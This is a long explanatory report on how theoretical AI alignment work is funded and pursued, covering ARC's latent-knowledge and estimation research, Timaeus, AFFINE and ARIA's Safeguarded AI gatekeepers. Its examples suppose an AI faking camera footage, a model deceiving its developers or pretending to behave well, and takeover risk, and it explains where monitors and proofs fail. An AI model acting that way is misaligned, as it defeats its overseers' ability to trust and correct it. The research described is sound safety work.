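The Survival and Flourishing Fund intends some of this. It says its system is meant to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", and variety of outlook has been one of Tallinn's criteria for choosing recommenders. This is a deliberate hedge against the panel being wrong. As a side effect, it can keep slow theory funded without anyone estimating the chance that AI will arrive late or deciding how much theory that chance would justify.

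### A funder who named the scenarios

In 2024 Ryan Kidd explained his personal decision to fund PIBBSS. Kidd co-directs MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, and has also given away money through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public. He thought much of the research PIBBSS supported had a low chance of succeeding but could be critical if the plan to use early AI systems to help align later ones failed, if AI capabilities jumped suddenly, or if AGI took longer to arrive than he expected. He considered these scenarios less likely.

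Kidd also looked at what everyone else was funding. He preferred MATS's mix of basic and applied research as an overall strategy, but AI companies and MATS already covered applied work well, so PIBBSS could sensibly specialise in the research they neglected.

This is the closest any private funder of this work came to a written hedge. Kidd named the scenarios in advance and considered the whole field's portfolio, though he gave no probabilities and no condition for stopping. Only one of his three scenarios is about long timelines. The other two could happen soon, and the research would be useful then only if it were already far enough along. A donor who agreed with Kidd could therefore keep supporting PIBBSS as forecasts shortened, but would have to believe that an unfinished theory is better than none.

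Annual grants have another weakness as a hedge against late AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to the success of AI. If progress stalled, AI companies could lose most of their value, and safety funders would become poorer just when slow theory had time to mature. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter because money would be worth less in such a world. That seems right for urgent work on current systems, but it is wrong for a twenty-year research programme, which would need the money most then. A funder insuring against late AI would do better to give theorists several years' money while AI companies are valuable, rather than the one-year grants in the table.

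### How small the field is

The annual shallow reviews of technical AI safety, published from 2023 to 2025, list the field's research agendas and estimate how many people work on each. They usually estimate between one and ten full-time people for a theory agenda. These are rough guesses, and the editors have regrouped the agendas between editions, so the estimates are not reliable evidence of a trend. The 2025 edition does not collate funding.

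Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. If the agendas closest to agent foundations employed 20 to 40 people in total, a range used here only for illustration, they would have made up 3% to 7% of the field in 2025, similar to their share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. If the number of theorists had stayed the same since 2022, their share of the field would have halved.

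*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share of the round at 86%. On that figure, the six theory recipients would have received about 5.6% of the AI money, slightly more than their share of the whole round. Their $1.67 million would fund about eleven researchers for a year at a cost of $150,000 each.

### A month with no results expected

AFFINE's two 2025 grants were for technical research and algorithm design. It seems to have funded its best-known activity, a month-long seminar, separately, since the organisers told donors that they had raised nothing before. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to gather about 35 people in a Czech chateau. A private donor had covered this amount by mid-February 2026, and thirty participants came that spring. Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors.

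The organisers told donors not to expect new research from the month. They wanted people to understand the alignment problem well enough to work on it later, to explain it to governments, or to start organisations once money was plentiful. They also hoped to keep about ten participants on for another eleven months, and published an estimate of what different sums would achieve:

| Total raised | What it pays for | Share of the project's full value, by AFFINE's estimate |
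|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | The seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and a full fellowship | 100% |

On these figures, the $60,000 that turns a seminar into a minimal fellowship buys almost as much as the next $1.4 million. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on alignment at MIRI for about seven years, strongly advised donors to fund the fellowship too. He thought people need several years to learn to approach the problem, with little feedback along the way, so a month by itself might largely go to waste. After the seminar, the longer fellowship was still only a plan. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and eventually wants to build a permanent hub.

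Another researcher, Johannes Mayer, doubted that the organisers knew how to teach the necessary skills. In his experience, people who try to work on alignment retreat into studying mathematics or other people's writing, because the next step there is always clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, agreed this was a danger and said the programme would try to teach the skills, though he did not expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer still thought the project was probably worth doing and later joined it as a mentor.

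### Do funders prefer work they can easily judge?

AFFINE's organisers blame the shortage of such research partly on incentives. They argue that funders and training programmes reward results that an outsider can recognise within months, and that this draws newcomers away from the deeper questions. Many theorists agree. Kaarel Hänni, who supported the seminar proposal, complained that most other programmes were "mostly creating coding minions for ML labs". But the people who make this complaint often have an interest in it. Five of the researchers who backed the proposal, including Hänni and Demski, later became mentors at the seminar.

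Better evidence comes from the funding side. The recommender who wrote about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late-2021 round listed what an organisation should do to get money from it, as opposed to what he would have liked it to do. The list included being legible, fitting an existing category of work and having a recognisable story about impact. He gave this advice even though the round had more money than good applications and the process was designed to let one enthusiast overrule everyone else. A funder that required consensus would presumably have favoured legible work even more.

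Open Philanthropy's dealings with MIRI point the same way, since its grants grew sharply only after one respected outsider had praised logical induction.

However, AFFINE's own fundraising counts against the strong version of its claim. A donor paid for the whole seminar after reading that it would probably produce no research. Donors had no results to judge, but they could see that Demski, Benson-Tilsen and others vouched for the organisers. Richard Ngo, another supporter, offered $5,000 to $10,000 of his own money if there was good reason to expect strong candidates. The 2025 grants in the table also went mostly to people with long public records. Funders seem to accept a reputation in place of results, which helps established theorists but not newcomers with unusual ideas, who have neither.

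Some funders also have reasons unrelated to legibility to avoid ambitious research. In May 2026, Braun wrote in *Dan Braun's Shortform* that job and funding incentives were biased against ambition, and thanked people who had tried ambitious directions that failed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, replied that it depended on the direction. He was glad that people had pursued the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work, but he thought attempts to understand the internal workings of neural networks had probably harmed the field overall, because able people could have been doing something else. A funder who shares that view may understand a theory proposal and still turn it down.

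The seminar's organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output. According to the organisers, the participants did not believe this and tried to work out what was secretly wanted of them. Halfway through, the organisers stopped the event to tell everyone that they were focusing far too much on legible results. A funded month without deadlines was not enough to remove this habit. Participants may have learned it from years of applying for grants and jobs, so funders may still be partly to blame.

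Funders can avoid having to predict the value of research by awarding prizes for finished work. Max Harms now runs a small Corrigibility Research Fund that awards such prizes. It gave out $27,000 in July 2026, and *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced another $48,000 in September. The two rounds covered about two dozen researchers, with an average of around $3,000 each. The largest prize for work Harms describes as a clear advance was $14,000. He hopes that regular and larger prizes will eventually motivate people to aim for them. At their present size they can't replace a salary, and a theorist who needs ten years to reach a result would need another source of income until then.

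## 2021–2026: Theory about neural networks at ARC and Timaeus

Two other groups stayed with mathematics but studied trained neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to predict a network's behaviour from its internal workings. Timaeus uses singular learning theory to study how networks change during training. Both groups can check parts of their theory by experiment, which MIRI's theorists mostly could not do.

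### Getting a model to report what it knows

Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Alignment Research Center*. At the end of that year, ARC described a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge. In its main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through cameras. To do the job well, the system needs an internal record of where the diamond is. But it could satisfy its owners by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the cameras.

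The owners want to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on the information the system has. They could train a "reporter" on cases where they know the right answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One passes on the system's information, while the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Their answers differ only when the camera footage misleads people, and in those cases people cannot supply the right answer.

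ARC later tried to get round this by asking why the cameras show a diamond. Normally they show one because there is a diamond in the vault. If they ever show one for a different reason, the owners should be suspicious, even if the picture looks perfect. ARC calls this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. It requires a usable definition of the "reason" for a network's behaviour, and ARC has devoted much of its work since 2022 to finding one.

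### Explanations that are not proofs

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe something they cannot prove. For example, they can estimate how many twin primes there are, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number *x*, about one number in every ln *x* is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in every (ln *x*)² numbers. Summing this over the numbers up to one million predicts about 6,250 pairs, but there are 8,169. The estimate is too low partly because the two are not independent, since *n* + 2 is always odd when *n* is odd. Correcting for this, and for similar effects with 3, 5 and the other primes, gives 8,248.

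In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether all such reasoning could follow one formal method, in which an estimator assumes independence until someone points out a reason not to. ARC suspects that every surprising fact about a computation has an explanation of this kind that is not much longer than a statement of the fact. A trained network is a computation, so if ARC is right, its behaviour should have such an explanation.

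The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has described its work on heuristic arguments as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Unlike a formal proof, a heuristic argument can turn out to be wrong. ARC also departs from mechanistic interpretability in not expecting people to understand its explanations, which could be as large as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to predict what the network will do.

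### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, proposed to estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would with the same amount of computing. They thought this goal led to most of ARC's progress that year, because it was more concrete than the earlier ones and closer to a useful application. They did not mention shorter timelines as a reason for the change.

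The application they had in mind was training a model to avoid catastrophes. A developer with a detector that recognises catastrophic outputs could train the model to make them less likely, but would first need to know how likely they are. Random testing is of little use for estimating this if such outputs are extremely rare.

*Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the failure is

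10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester who waits for the whole failure to occur needs about 10¹⁸ trials. But if the tester knows that the failure has this structure, each condition should appear once in about a million trials, so three million trials give a rough estimate. With 100 million trials for each condition, which is still feasible, the tester would see each about 100 times and know its probability to within about 10%, and the product of the three probabilities to within about 17%.

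The estimate holds only if the conditions are independent. If the first condition raised the probability of each of the others to one in ten, the failure would have a probability of 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. A model that was trying to deceive its developers might well behave like this, since a single decision to deceive could trigger all three conditions. ARC's estimator therefore has to determine from the network itself which parts are independent.

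The general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Let a network take a random input *x* and a context *c*, which can stand for the question someone wants to ask about the network. For each context, let *m*(*c*) be the network's average output over random inputs, and *v*(*c*) the variance of that output. ARC conjectures that, for every network, there is a short explanation that allows an estimator *G* to achieve

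average of (*G*(*c*) − *m*(*c*))² ≤ ε² × average of *v*(*c*),

where both averages are over random contexts. The right-hand side is the squared error a tester would expect from 1/ε² random runs of the network, and *G* may take only about as long as those runs. If ε is 0.01, for instance, *G* has to match 10,000 runs. For a network that answers yes half the time, that means a typical error of half a percentage point.

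"Short" means roughly no longer than the network's list of parameters. The contexts are needed because an explanation that had to support only one answer could just contain that answer.

An explanation might be enough because it can reduce what the estimator has to check. For example, a circuit with 100 binary inputs might output 1 on 49% of input combinations, when simple reasoning suggests 50%. A tester would notice the difference after about 10,000 runs. But if the explanation includes the fact that only the first ten inputs matter, the estimator could check all 1,024 combinations of those ten and get the exact answer.

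*G* must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), ARC's Michael Winer explains it as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. His example is the question of whether numbers below 2³⁰ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 for even and −1 for odd. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 with an even number of prime factors, the total score is 40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04 for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator, given no reason for the unchecked numbers to lean either way, counts them as zero and divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000004. The second estimate is much closer to the truth here, but it would be badly wrong if the numbers had a bias and the estimator had been given no explanation of it.

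### What ARC has shown for random networks

ARC's strongest results so far are about untrained networks, whose parameters still have the random values from which training starts. The simplest case is a single artificial neuron that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the inputs follow a standard bell curve, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This formula is exact and requires no sample inputs, whereas an estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

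The calculation gets harder after the first layer, because the signals no longer exactly follow a bell curve and are correlated with each other. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) handle this with cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with averages and covariances. The later terms measure how far the signals depart from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking more of them takes more computation but usually gives a more accurate estimate.

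They proved that for a fixed number of layers and a high enough required accuracy, the algorithm beats sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width. The proof covers a simplified class of neurons, but the experiments used the standard kind. In networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when they had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

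The result on rare events is closer to what ARC needs. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 random runs. An event that rare would usually not occur in that many runs.

Wu and his colleagues also used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this is because their guarantees hold only for random networks, and a network stops being random as soon as training begins. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction. The next step would be to show that an estimator that works at one point in training can be updated to work at the next, which Hilton expects to be much harder.

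### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened the problem to everyone through its White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants write a program that estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer of a random network, given its parameters and a fixed computing budget. They may use any method, including sampling, according to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says such estimates matter because a highly intelligent system may not fall for artificial tests of its behaviour, so running it many times may not reveal what it would do in unusual situations.

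| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $100,000 |

Phase 1 went badly for ARC's approach. The organisers acknowledged in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best methods were mostly variations on sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey by one of the participants, reports that the gain from ARC's own third-order method fell from 46-fold with four hidden layers to 1.3-fold with 32, where the method also became unstable. The survey does not cover the most accurate methods because the leading entrants had published nothing.

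Some entrants did better by combining sampling with mechanistic estimates. One ran samples through the network, compared the results at the sixth layer with a mechanistic estimate, and used the difference to correct the final answer. This reduced the error by a factor of 2.39 on networks held back for testing. Mechanistic estimates may therefore improve sampling even where they cannot replace it.

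For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error depends on the number of layers divided by the width. By that measure, the Phase 2 networks are equivalent to the four-layer networks on which ARC had already beaten sampling. The change was reasonable in a contest meant to improve a particular kind of method, but it makes success in Phase 2 weaker evidence for the matching sampling principle, which is supposed to hold for every architecture. ARC also offered separate prizes for the best ideas, and wrote in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. Submissions closed on 17 October.

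Contestants had asked why ARC did not use trained networks, since those are the ones that matter for safety. An ARC researcher replied that trained networks contain all the mess of random networks plus a lot of added structure, so it makes sense to learn to handle the mess first. If that proves impossible, ARC wants to find out soon and give up the project.

### Objections from a former ARC researcher

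David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its larger plan. Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that a network has picked up from its data. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama" for a reason that lies in American politics rather than inside the network, so an explanation of the network has to assume that fact. But if the explanation can assume any regularity, it could also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, and then a model that was only pretending would go undetected.

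Another ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone this problem, then conceded that no realistic application could avoid it. Christiano gave a fuller answer in 2026, saying that ARC now wants to accept only simple facts about the data and to explain everything the network computes from them. ARC would accept "Obama follows Barack", for example, but not "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself. Winer adds that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, but nothing has shaped the outside world that way. ARC can therefore learn about the world from samples while refusing to trust samples of the model's behaviour. This distinction seems sensible, although Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the details.

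Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would waste effort. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use all its effort rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. Christiano replied that ARC no longer plans to choose what to explain. It wants a single explanation for everything the model has learned, with roughly as many parameters as the model, and relies on the estimator's computing time to handle the remaining unstructured detail. He admitted that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

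A further difficulty is that an explanation based on another agent's goals can fit both honest behavior and tampering. It is reasonable to expect food in a shop because competent staff want to stock the shelves. But "the cameras show a diamond because a competent AI wants them to" is true both of an AI that guards the diamond honestly and of one that has tampered with the cameras. Christiano agreed that this ambiguity is dangerous when a system builds another AI or hires people, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee the safety of every later system.

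Someone has to define what counts as a catastrophe before even a perfect estimator can estimate its probability. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and does not expect to test solutions for years. Christiano's partial answer is to ask about things people could observe. For example, an estimator would never report that a chess program wasn't trying to win, but it would give the program a lower chance of winning in those games. Similarly, people could use an estimator to find out how likely an investigation would be to uncover something badly wrong.

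According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave the full plan a 10 to 20% chance of success. Matolcsi's estimate was much lower, though there seemed to be a decent chance that the work would produce some useful technique along the way.

### Why Christiano returned to ARC

Christiano had spent part of the time in between in the US government, working on evaluating advanced AI. By early September 2026 he had announced that he was returning to ARC as executive director, while Jacob Hilton would remain head of research. Christiano continued to work for the government one day a week, and that month he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee.

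His announcement gives the clearest argument for doing this kind of theory when little time may be left. He guessed there was a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI would fail before AI became broadly superhuman. If they did, he expected slowing down to gain people months or years, not decades. He thought even a four-year delay was less likely than not.

Christiano sees two problems with waiting to do the research during that delay, with help from stronger AI. First, he expects the period to be chaotic. People would be dealing with immediate threats and might struggle to judge unfamiliar ideas from AI systems quickly enough to rely on them. Second, he thinks researchers would learn little about the problem by waiting. The AI of 2026 looks much as he had expected in 2016, and he expects the remaining changes on the way to superhuman AI to be no larger. So researchers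 can already study the kind of system they would have to fix.

He described ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, which he considers less than 50% likely. Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

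From this he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current level, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He did not publish the full calculation, but it is easy to see how such a figure could arise. If success removed half the risk, and two-fifths of that benefit depended on work done now, the reduction would be

10% × 50% × 40% = 2%.

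The result depends heavily on the first number. Someone who gave ARC a 1% chance would expect a reduction from 20% to 19.96%, and might reasonably prefer to work on something else.

Much of the discussion that followed was about the other 70 to 80%. A commenter asked how existing methods could be so likely to work for superhuman AI when Christiano had just written that current models were not aligned with what people want. Christiano replied that by "break down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. Methods could avoid this in principle and still fail because companies applied them badly. He thought this fairly likely, and called it one of the main arguments against working at a place like ARC, since a capable person could instead help apply the existing methods properly.

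The commenter also doubted that the field had any real methods beyond ordinary training that rewards better behaviour. If that is right, the 20 to 30% figure is too low, and the case for a backup plan is stronger than Christiano claimed.

Christiano defends ARC's work as a hedge against the failure of existing methods, which is when it would be most valuable. This is a different risk from the one that would justify a twenty-year programme. Existing methods could fail whether AI arrived early or late, so shorter timelines reduce ARC's chance of finishing but do not make that failure any less likely. He also gave a probability and a way to find out that he was wrong. If ARC fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will know within 6 to 12 months. These are a research director's reasons, and a funder may have had others.

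### ARC's staff and money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, and one person in operations. It paused hiring in January 2024, was recruiting again by November 2025, and expected to grow rapidly after Christiano's return. It wanted to hire an "automation lead", among others, because it hopes to give more of the work to AI. Buck Shlegeris, who has publicly praised ARC's theoretical work, is on its board.

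ARC's funding is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy had given it a little over $260,000 by July 2022. The UK AI Security Institute paid for the work on random networks through its Alignment Project, and one of the paper's lead authors also had a fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. If ARC's six current staff cost $150,000 each, or $900,000 a year in total, the Open Philanthropy money would cover them for less than four months. The known grants are too few to show whether any funder gave ARC more or less as forecasts changed.

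### How Timaeus measures what a network has learned

Timaeus's mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed before the current kind of AI existed. The theory's central quantity is the learning coefficient, and Timaeus mostly uses a local version that describes a single trained network.

Imagine the loss as a landscape, with the network at the bottom of a valley. Now measure the volume *V* of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the bottom. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε:

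*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. (The formula sometimes also includes a logarithm.) A small λ means that many nearby settings do almost as well, so the network's parameters don't need to be set as precisely.

Two networks with the same number of parameters can have different values of λ, and the one with the lower λ is effectively simpler. For example, two networks might each have only two parameters, *a* and *b*. If the first network's loss is *a*² + *b*², the settings within ε of the minimum form a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the second network's loss is just *a*², then *b* makes no difference. With *b* between −1 and 1, the area is 4√ε, so λ is ½. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first area becomes 100 times smaller and the second only 10 times smaller.

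The coefficient matters because of how it affects learning in Watanabe's theory. An ideal Bayesian learner that has seen *n* examples prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

*n* × loss + λ × ln *n*.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, while a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. After 10,000 examples, the complicated solution's first term is lower by 100 but its second is higher by 184, so the learner uses the simple one. After 100,000 examples, the first term is lower by 1,000 and the second is higher by only 230, so the learner uses the complicated one. The switch happens at about 20,000 examples. A learner can therefore change its solution quite suddenly as it sees more data, and the new solution may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

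Companies do not train their networks by Bayesian inference, so this is at best an approximate guide to real training. Researchers also cannot measure the volume directly in a network with millions of parameters, so they sample parameter values near the trained ones and record how much the loss rises. A larger rise means a larger coefficient.

In 2024 Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues, several of them at Timaeus, tried this on a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had two layers and about 3 million parameters. They followed its coefficient through 50,000 training steps and used the changes to divide training into five stages. In the first, which ended around step 900, the model learned which words tend to follow each other. Between about steps 8,500 and 17,000 it developed induction heads, components that let it continue a pattern from earlier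 in the same text. Just before that, the coefficient fell slightly while the loss kept improving, so by this measure the model became simpler as it got better.

This is evidence that the coefficient tracks something real in a transformer. But the researchers confirmed the stages with tests for behaviours they already knew about. To make an AI system safer, they would need to find a change that nobody had thought to test for, in a model many thousands of times larger.

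Timaeus has attracted more money than most theory groups. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000, which Open Philanthropy recommended in January 2025. That is nearly as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the six agent foundations recipients that year. The fund also supported Timaeus in 2025.

Open Philanthropy made its grants to Timaeus while leading forecasters were shortening their timelines. It explained in two published sentences that Timaeus studies how training data and network design determine the way models generalise, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". It did not mention the possibility that AI would arrive late. If Open Philanthropy saw Timaeus as a way to understand models that companies were already training, shorter timelines gave it little reason to hold back. The grants would then reflect a changed view of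 how theory helps rather than a hedge across timelines, but two sentences are weak evidence for either explanation.

### Did working on real networks bring the payoff closer?

ARC can now measure how much better or worse its estimators are than rival methods, which nobody could do for a theorem about ideal agents. Phase 1 of its contest showed within weeks that the estimators performed poorly on deep networks. This kind of test also partly answers the complaint that outsiders cannot judge theoretical work, because a funder does not have to understand cumulants to see whether they beat sampling.

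The safety method still looks distant. Winer describes how ARC would watch a model's training, turn the structure it finds into advice for an estimator, allow for real-world data, and then train the model to make catastrophes less likely. By mid-2026 ARC had good estimators only for some random systems. It did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding structure, and Winer wrote that continued failure at that step would be "a huge red flag".

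Timaeus can apply its measurements to a trained network straight away, so its theory may be closer to a practical tool. But being able to measure a model doesn't mean being able to correct it, and the published case for its grants was still about applications that might come later.

Interpretability teams at two AI companies brought their work closer to practical use by changing their goals. They too had studied trained networks from the beginning, and for years they hoped to understand them completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it could tackle directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. ARC still aims for a complete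 explanation, and Christiano still gives it only about a one in ten chance of getting there in time.

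## 2024–2026: The British government's programme for mathematically guaranteed AI safety

In early 2024 ARIA, the British research agency, started Safeguarded AI, a programme with £59 million, several times what Open Philanthropy gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Its aim was stricter than that of ARC, which accepts that its explanations of a network may turn out to be wrong. ARIA wanted an AI system to act only when a computer could check a proof that the risk of harm was acceptably low. It changed the plan substantially after AI progressed faster than its staff expected, and they explained publicly how they made the decision.

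### A gatekeeper between the AI and the world

The first programme director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer. In the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objected to how companies test their models. They try a finite list of questions, or ask skilled people to provoke the model into misbehaving. These tests can show that a model is unsafe, but testers who find no fault still know little about the questions nobody tried. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for an infinite range of starting conditions.

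The proposed safeguard, which Dalrymple called a gatekeeper, needs the three components that Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

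A small, simple program can check a proof that took a powerful AI system a long time to find, just as a completed sudoku is much easier to check than to solve. People can therefore rely on the proof without trusting the system that found it. For this reason, Dalrymple planned to use advanced AI for most of the hard work, including drafting the world model and training a controller that was easy to verify. Human experts would audit the world model, since every guarantee would depend on it.

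ARIA divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. The tools were a mathematical language for models and specifications, and software to store them and check proofs. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine learning part.

### What a proof about an electricity grid would cover

ARIA's August 2024 call for applications, *Safeguarded AI*, suggested balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid as one possible use. ARIA later funded a grid project at the University of Oxford. According to the university's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, the researchers want AI agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Grid companies had not adopted such agents because nobody could guarantee that they were safe.

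A much simplified example shows how a guarantee could work. Let *x* be the grid's shortfall of power in gigawatts (GW), with a negative number for a surplus. The specification requires *x* to stay between −1 and 1. Each minute the AI orders a change *u* in the output of the batteries, of up to 0.5 GW either way, and demand changes unpredictably by *w*. The world model is

next *x* = *x* − *u* + *w*,

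with the assumption that *w* is never more than 0.3 GW in either direction.

The gatekeeper allows an order only if *x* − *u* is between −0.7 and 0.7. The next shortfall or surplus then can't exceed 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 GW. The same argument applies to every later minute, so the grid never leaves the permitted range. An acceptable order always exists, because the batteries can bring even a 1 GW shortfall down to 0.5 GW. The AI can choose its orders by any method, however obscure, and the gatekeeper needs only one subtraction to check each one. If the AI proposes an unacceptable order, a simple backup controller takes over and reduces the imbalance as fast as it can.

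The proof covers every pattern of demand that the model allows, which no amount of testing could do. But the figure of 0.3 GW is one of the model's assumptions. If a new night-time tariff made about 114,000 cars start charging in the same minute, at 7 kilowatts each, demand would jump by 0.8 GW, and a shortfall of 0.7 GW would become 1.5 GW. The proof would still be valid, but the 0.3 GW assumption would be false.

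A realistic specification would instead limit the probability of leaving the safe range. If the model's estimate of the chance of a change above 0.3 GW is at most one in a million each minute, the chance of leaving the safe range over a day (1,440 minutes) is at most 0.14%. If the true chance per minute is one in ten thousand, the upper bound for the day should have been about 14%. The verifier would still approve the first calculation because it takes the model's figure as given.

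### Can anyone build a good enough model?

This dependence on the model is the main objection to guaranteed safety. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Dickson thought that even with such rules, it would be very difficult to collect data about the state of the world accurate enough for a strong proof.

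Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that an inexact model can still be useful if it is sound, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen. For example, a sound model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, rather than its exact value.

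In the grid example, an engineer who was unsure about the 0.3 GW limit could raise it to 0.5. The gatekeeper would then have to keep *x* − *u* within 0.5, which the batteries can just manage. With any higher limit, no controller could keep the grid safe in every case the model allows, and the operator would have to buy more batteries or accept a weaker specification. So caution makes a model more trustworthy but can make useful guarantees impossible. One critic of Ammann's reply thought this would happen almost everywhere, and called the claim that sound and useful models were feasible "risible".

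Ammann's second defence was to monitor the system while it runs. If demand changed by 0.4 GW when the model allowed only 0.3, the monitor would detect this and switch to the backup controller. This would work well if demand gradually became more volatile, but less well if the first warning were a jump of 0.8 GW. The same critic, who had been offered co-authorship of the original paper, said monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed they had a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks the condition. But "guaranteed" is too strong a word for what the method can deliver, and at least one person working on the approach agreed.

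Biology is a harder case than electricity. Some advocates hoped to build DNA-synthesis machines that provably could not make anything dangerous. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an Anthropic researcher, said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such a biological proposal would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann replied that you could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a whole human body, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admitted that the wider system she had in mind was too hard for current technology.

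Much of the disagreement is about scope. Ammann recommended the approach for well-understood systems, such as grids and supply chains, and thought it unpromising for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safety in ordinary language. Her critic complained that advocates describe narrow, closed systems when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and powerful general AI when asked why guarantees matter. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need. Ammann's best answer was that many narrow guarantees could together protect a good deal of critical infrastructure, though she did not claim that they would solve alignment.

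#### Whether AI can write the models

Dickson also objected that, although AI was getting better at finding proofs, writing the model and the specification was harder. If that took superintelligence, AI's help would come too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling well before superintelligence, with people checking the results.

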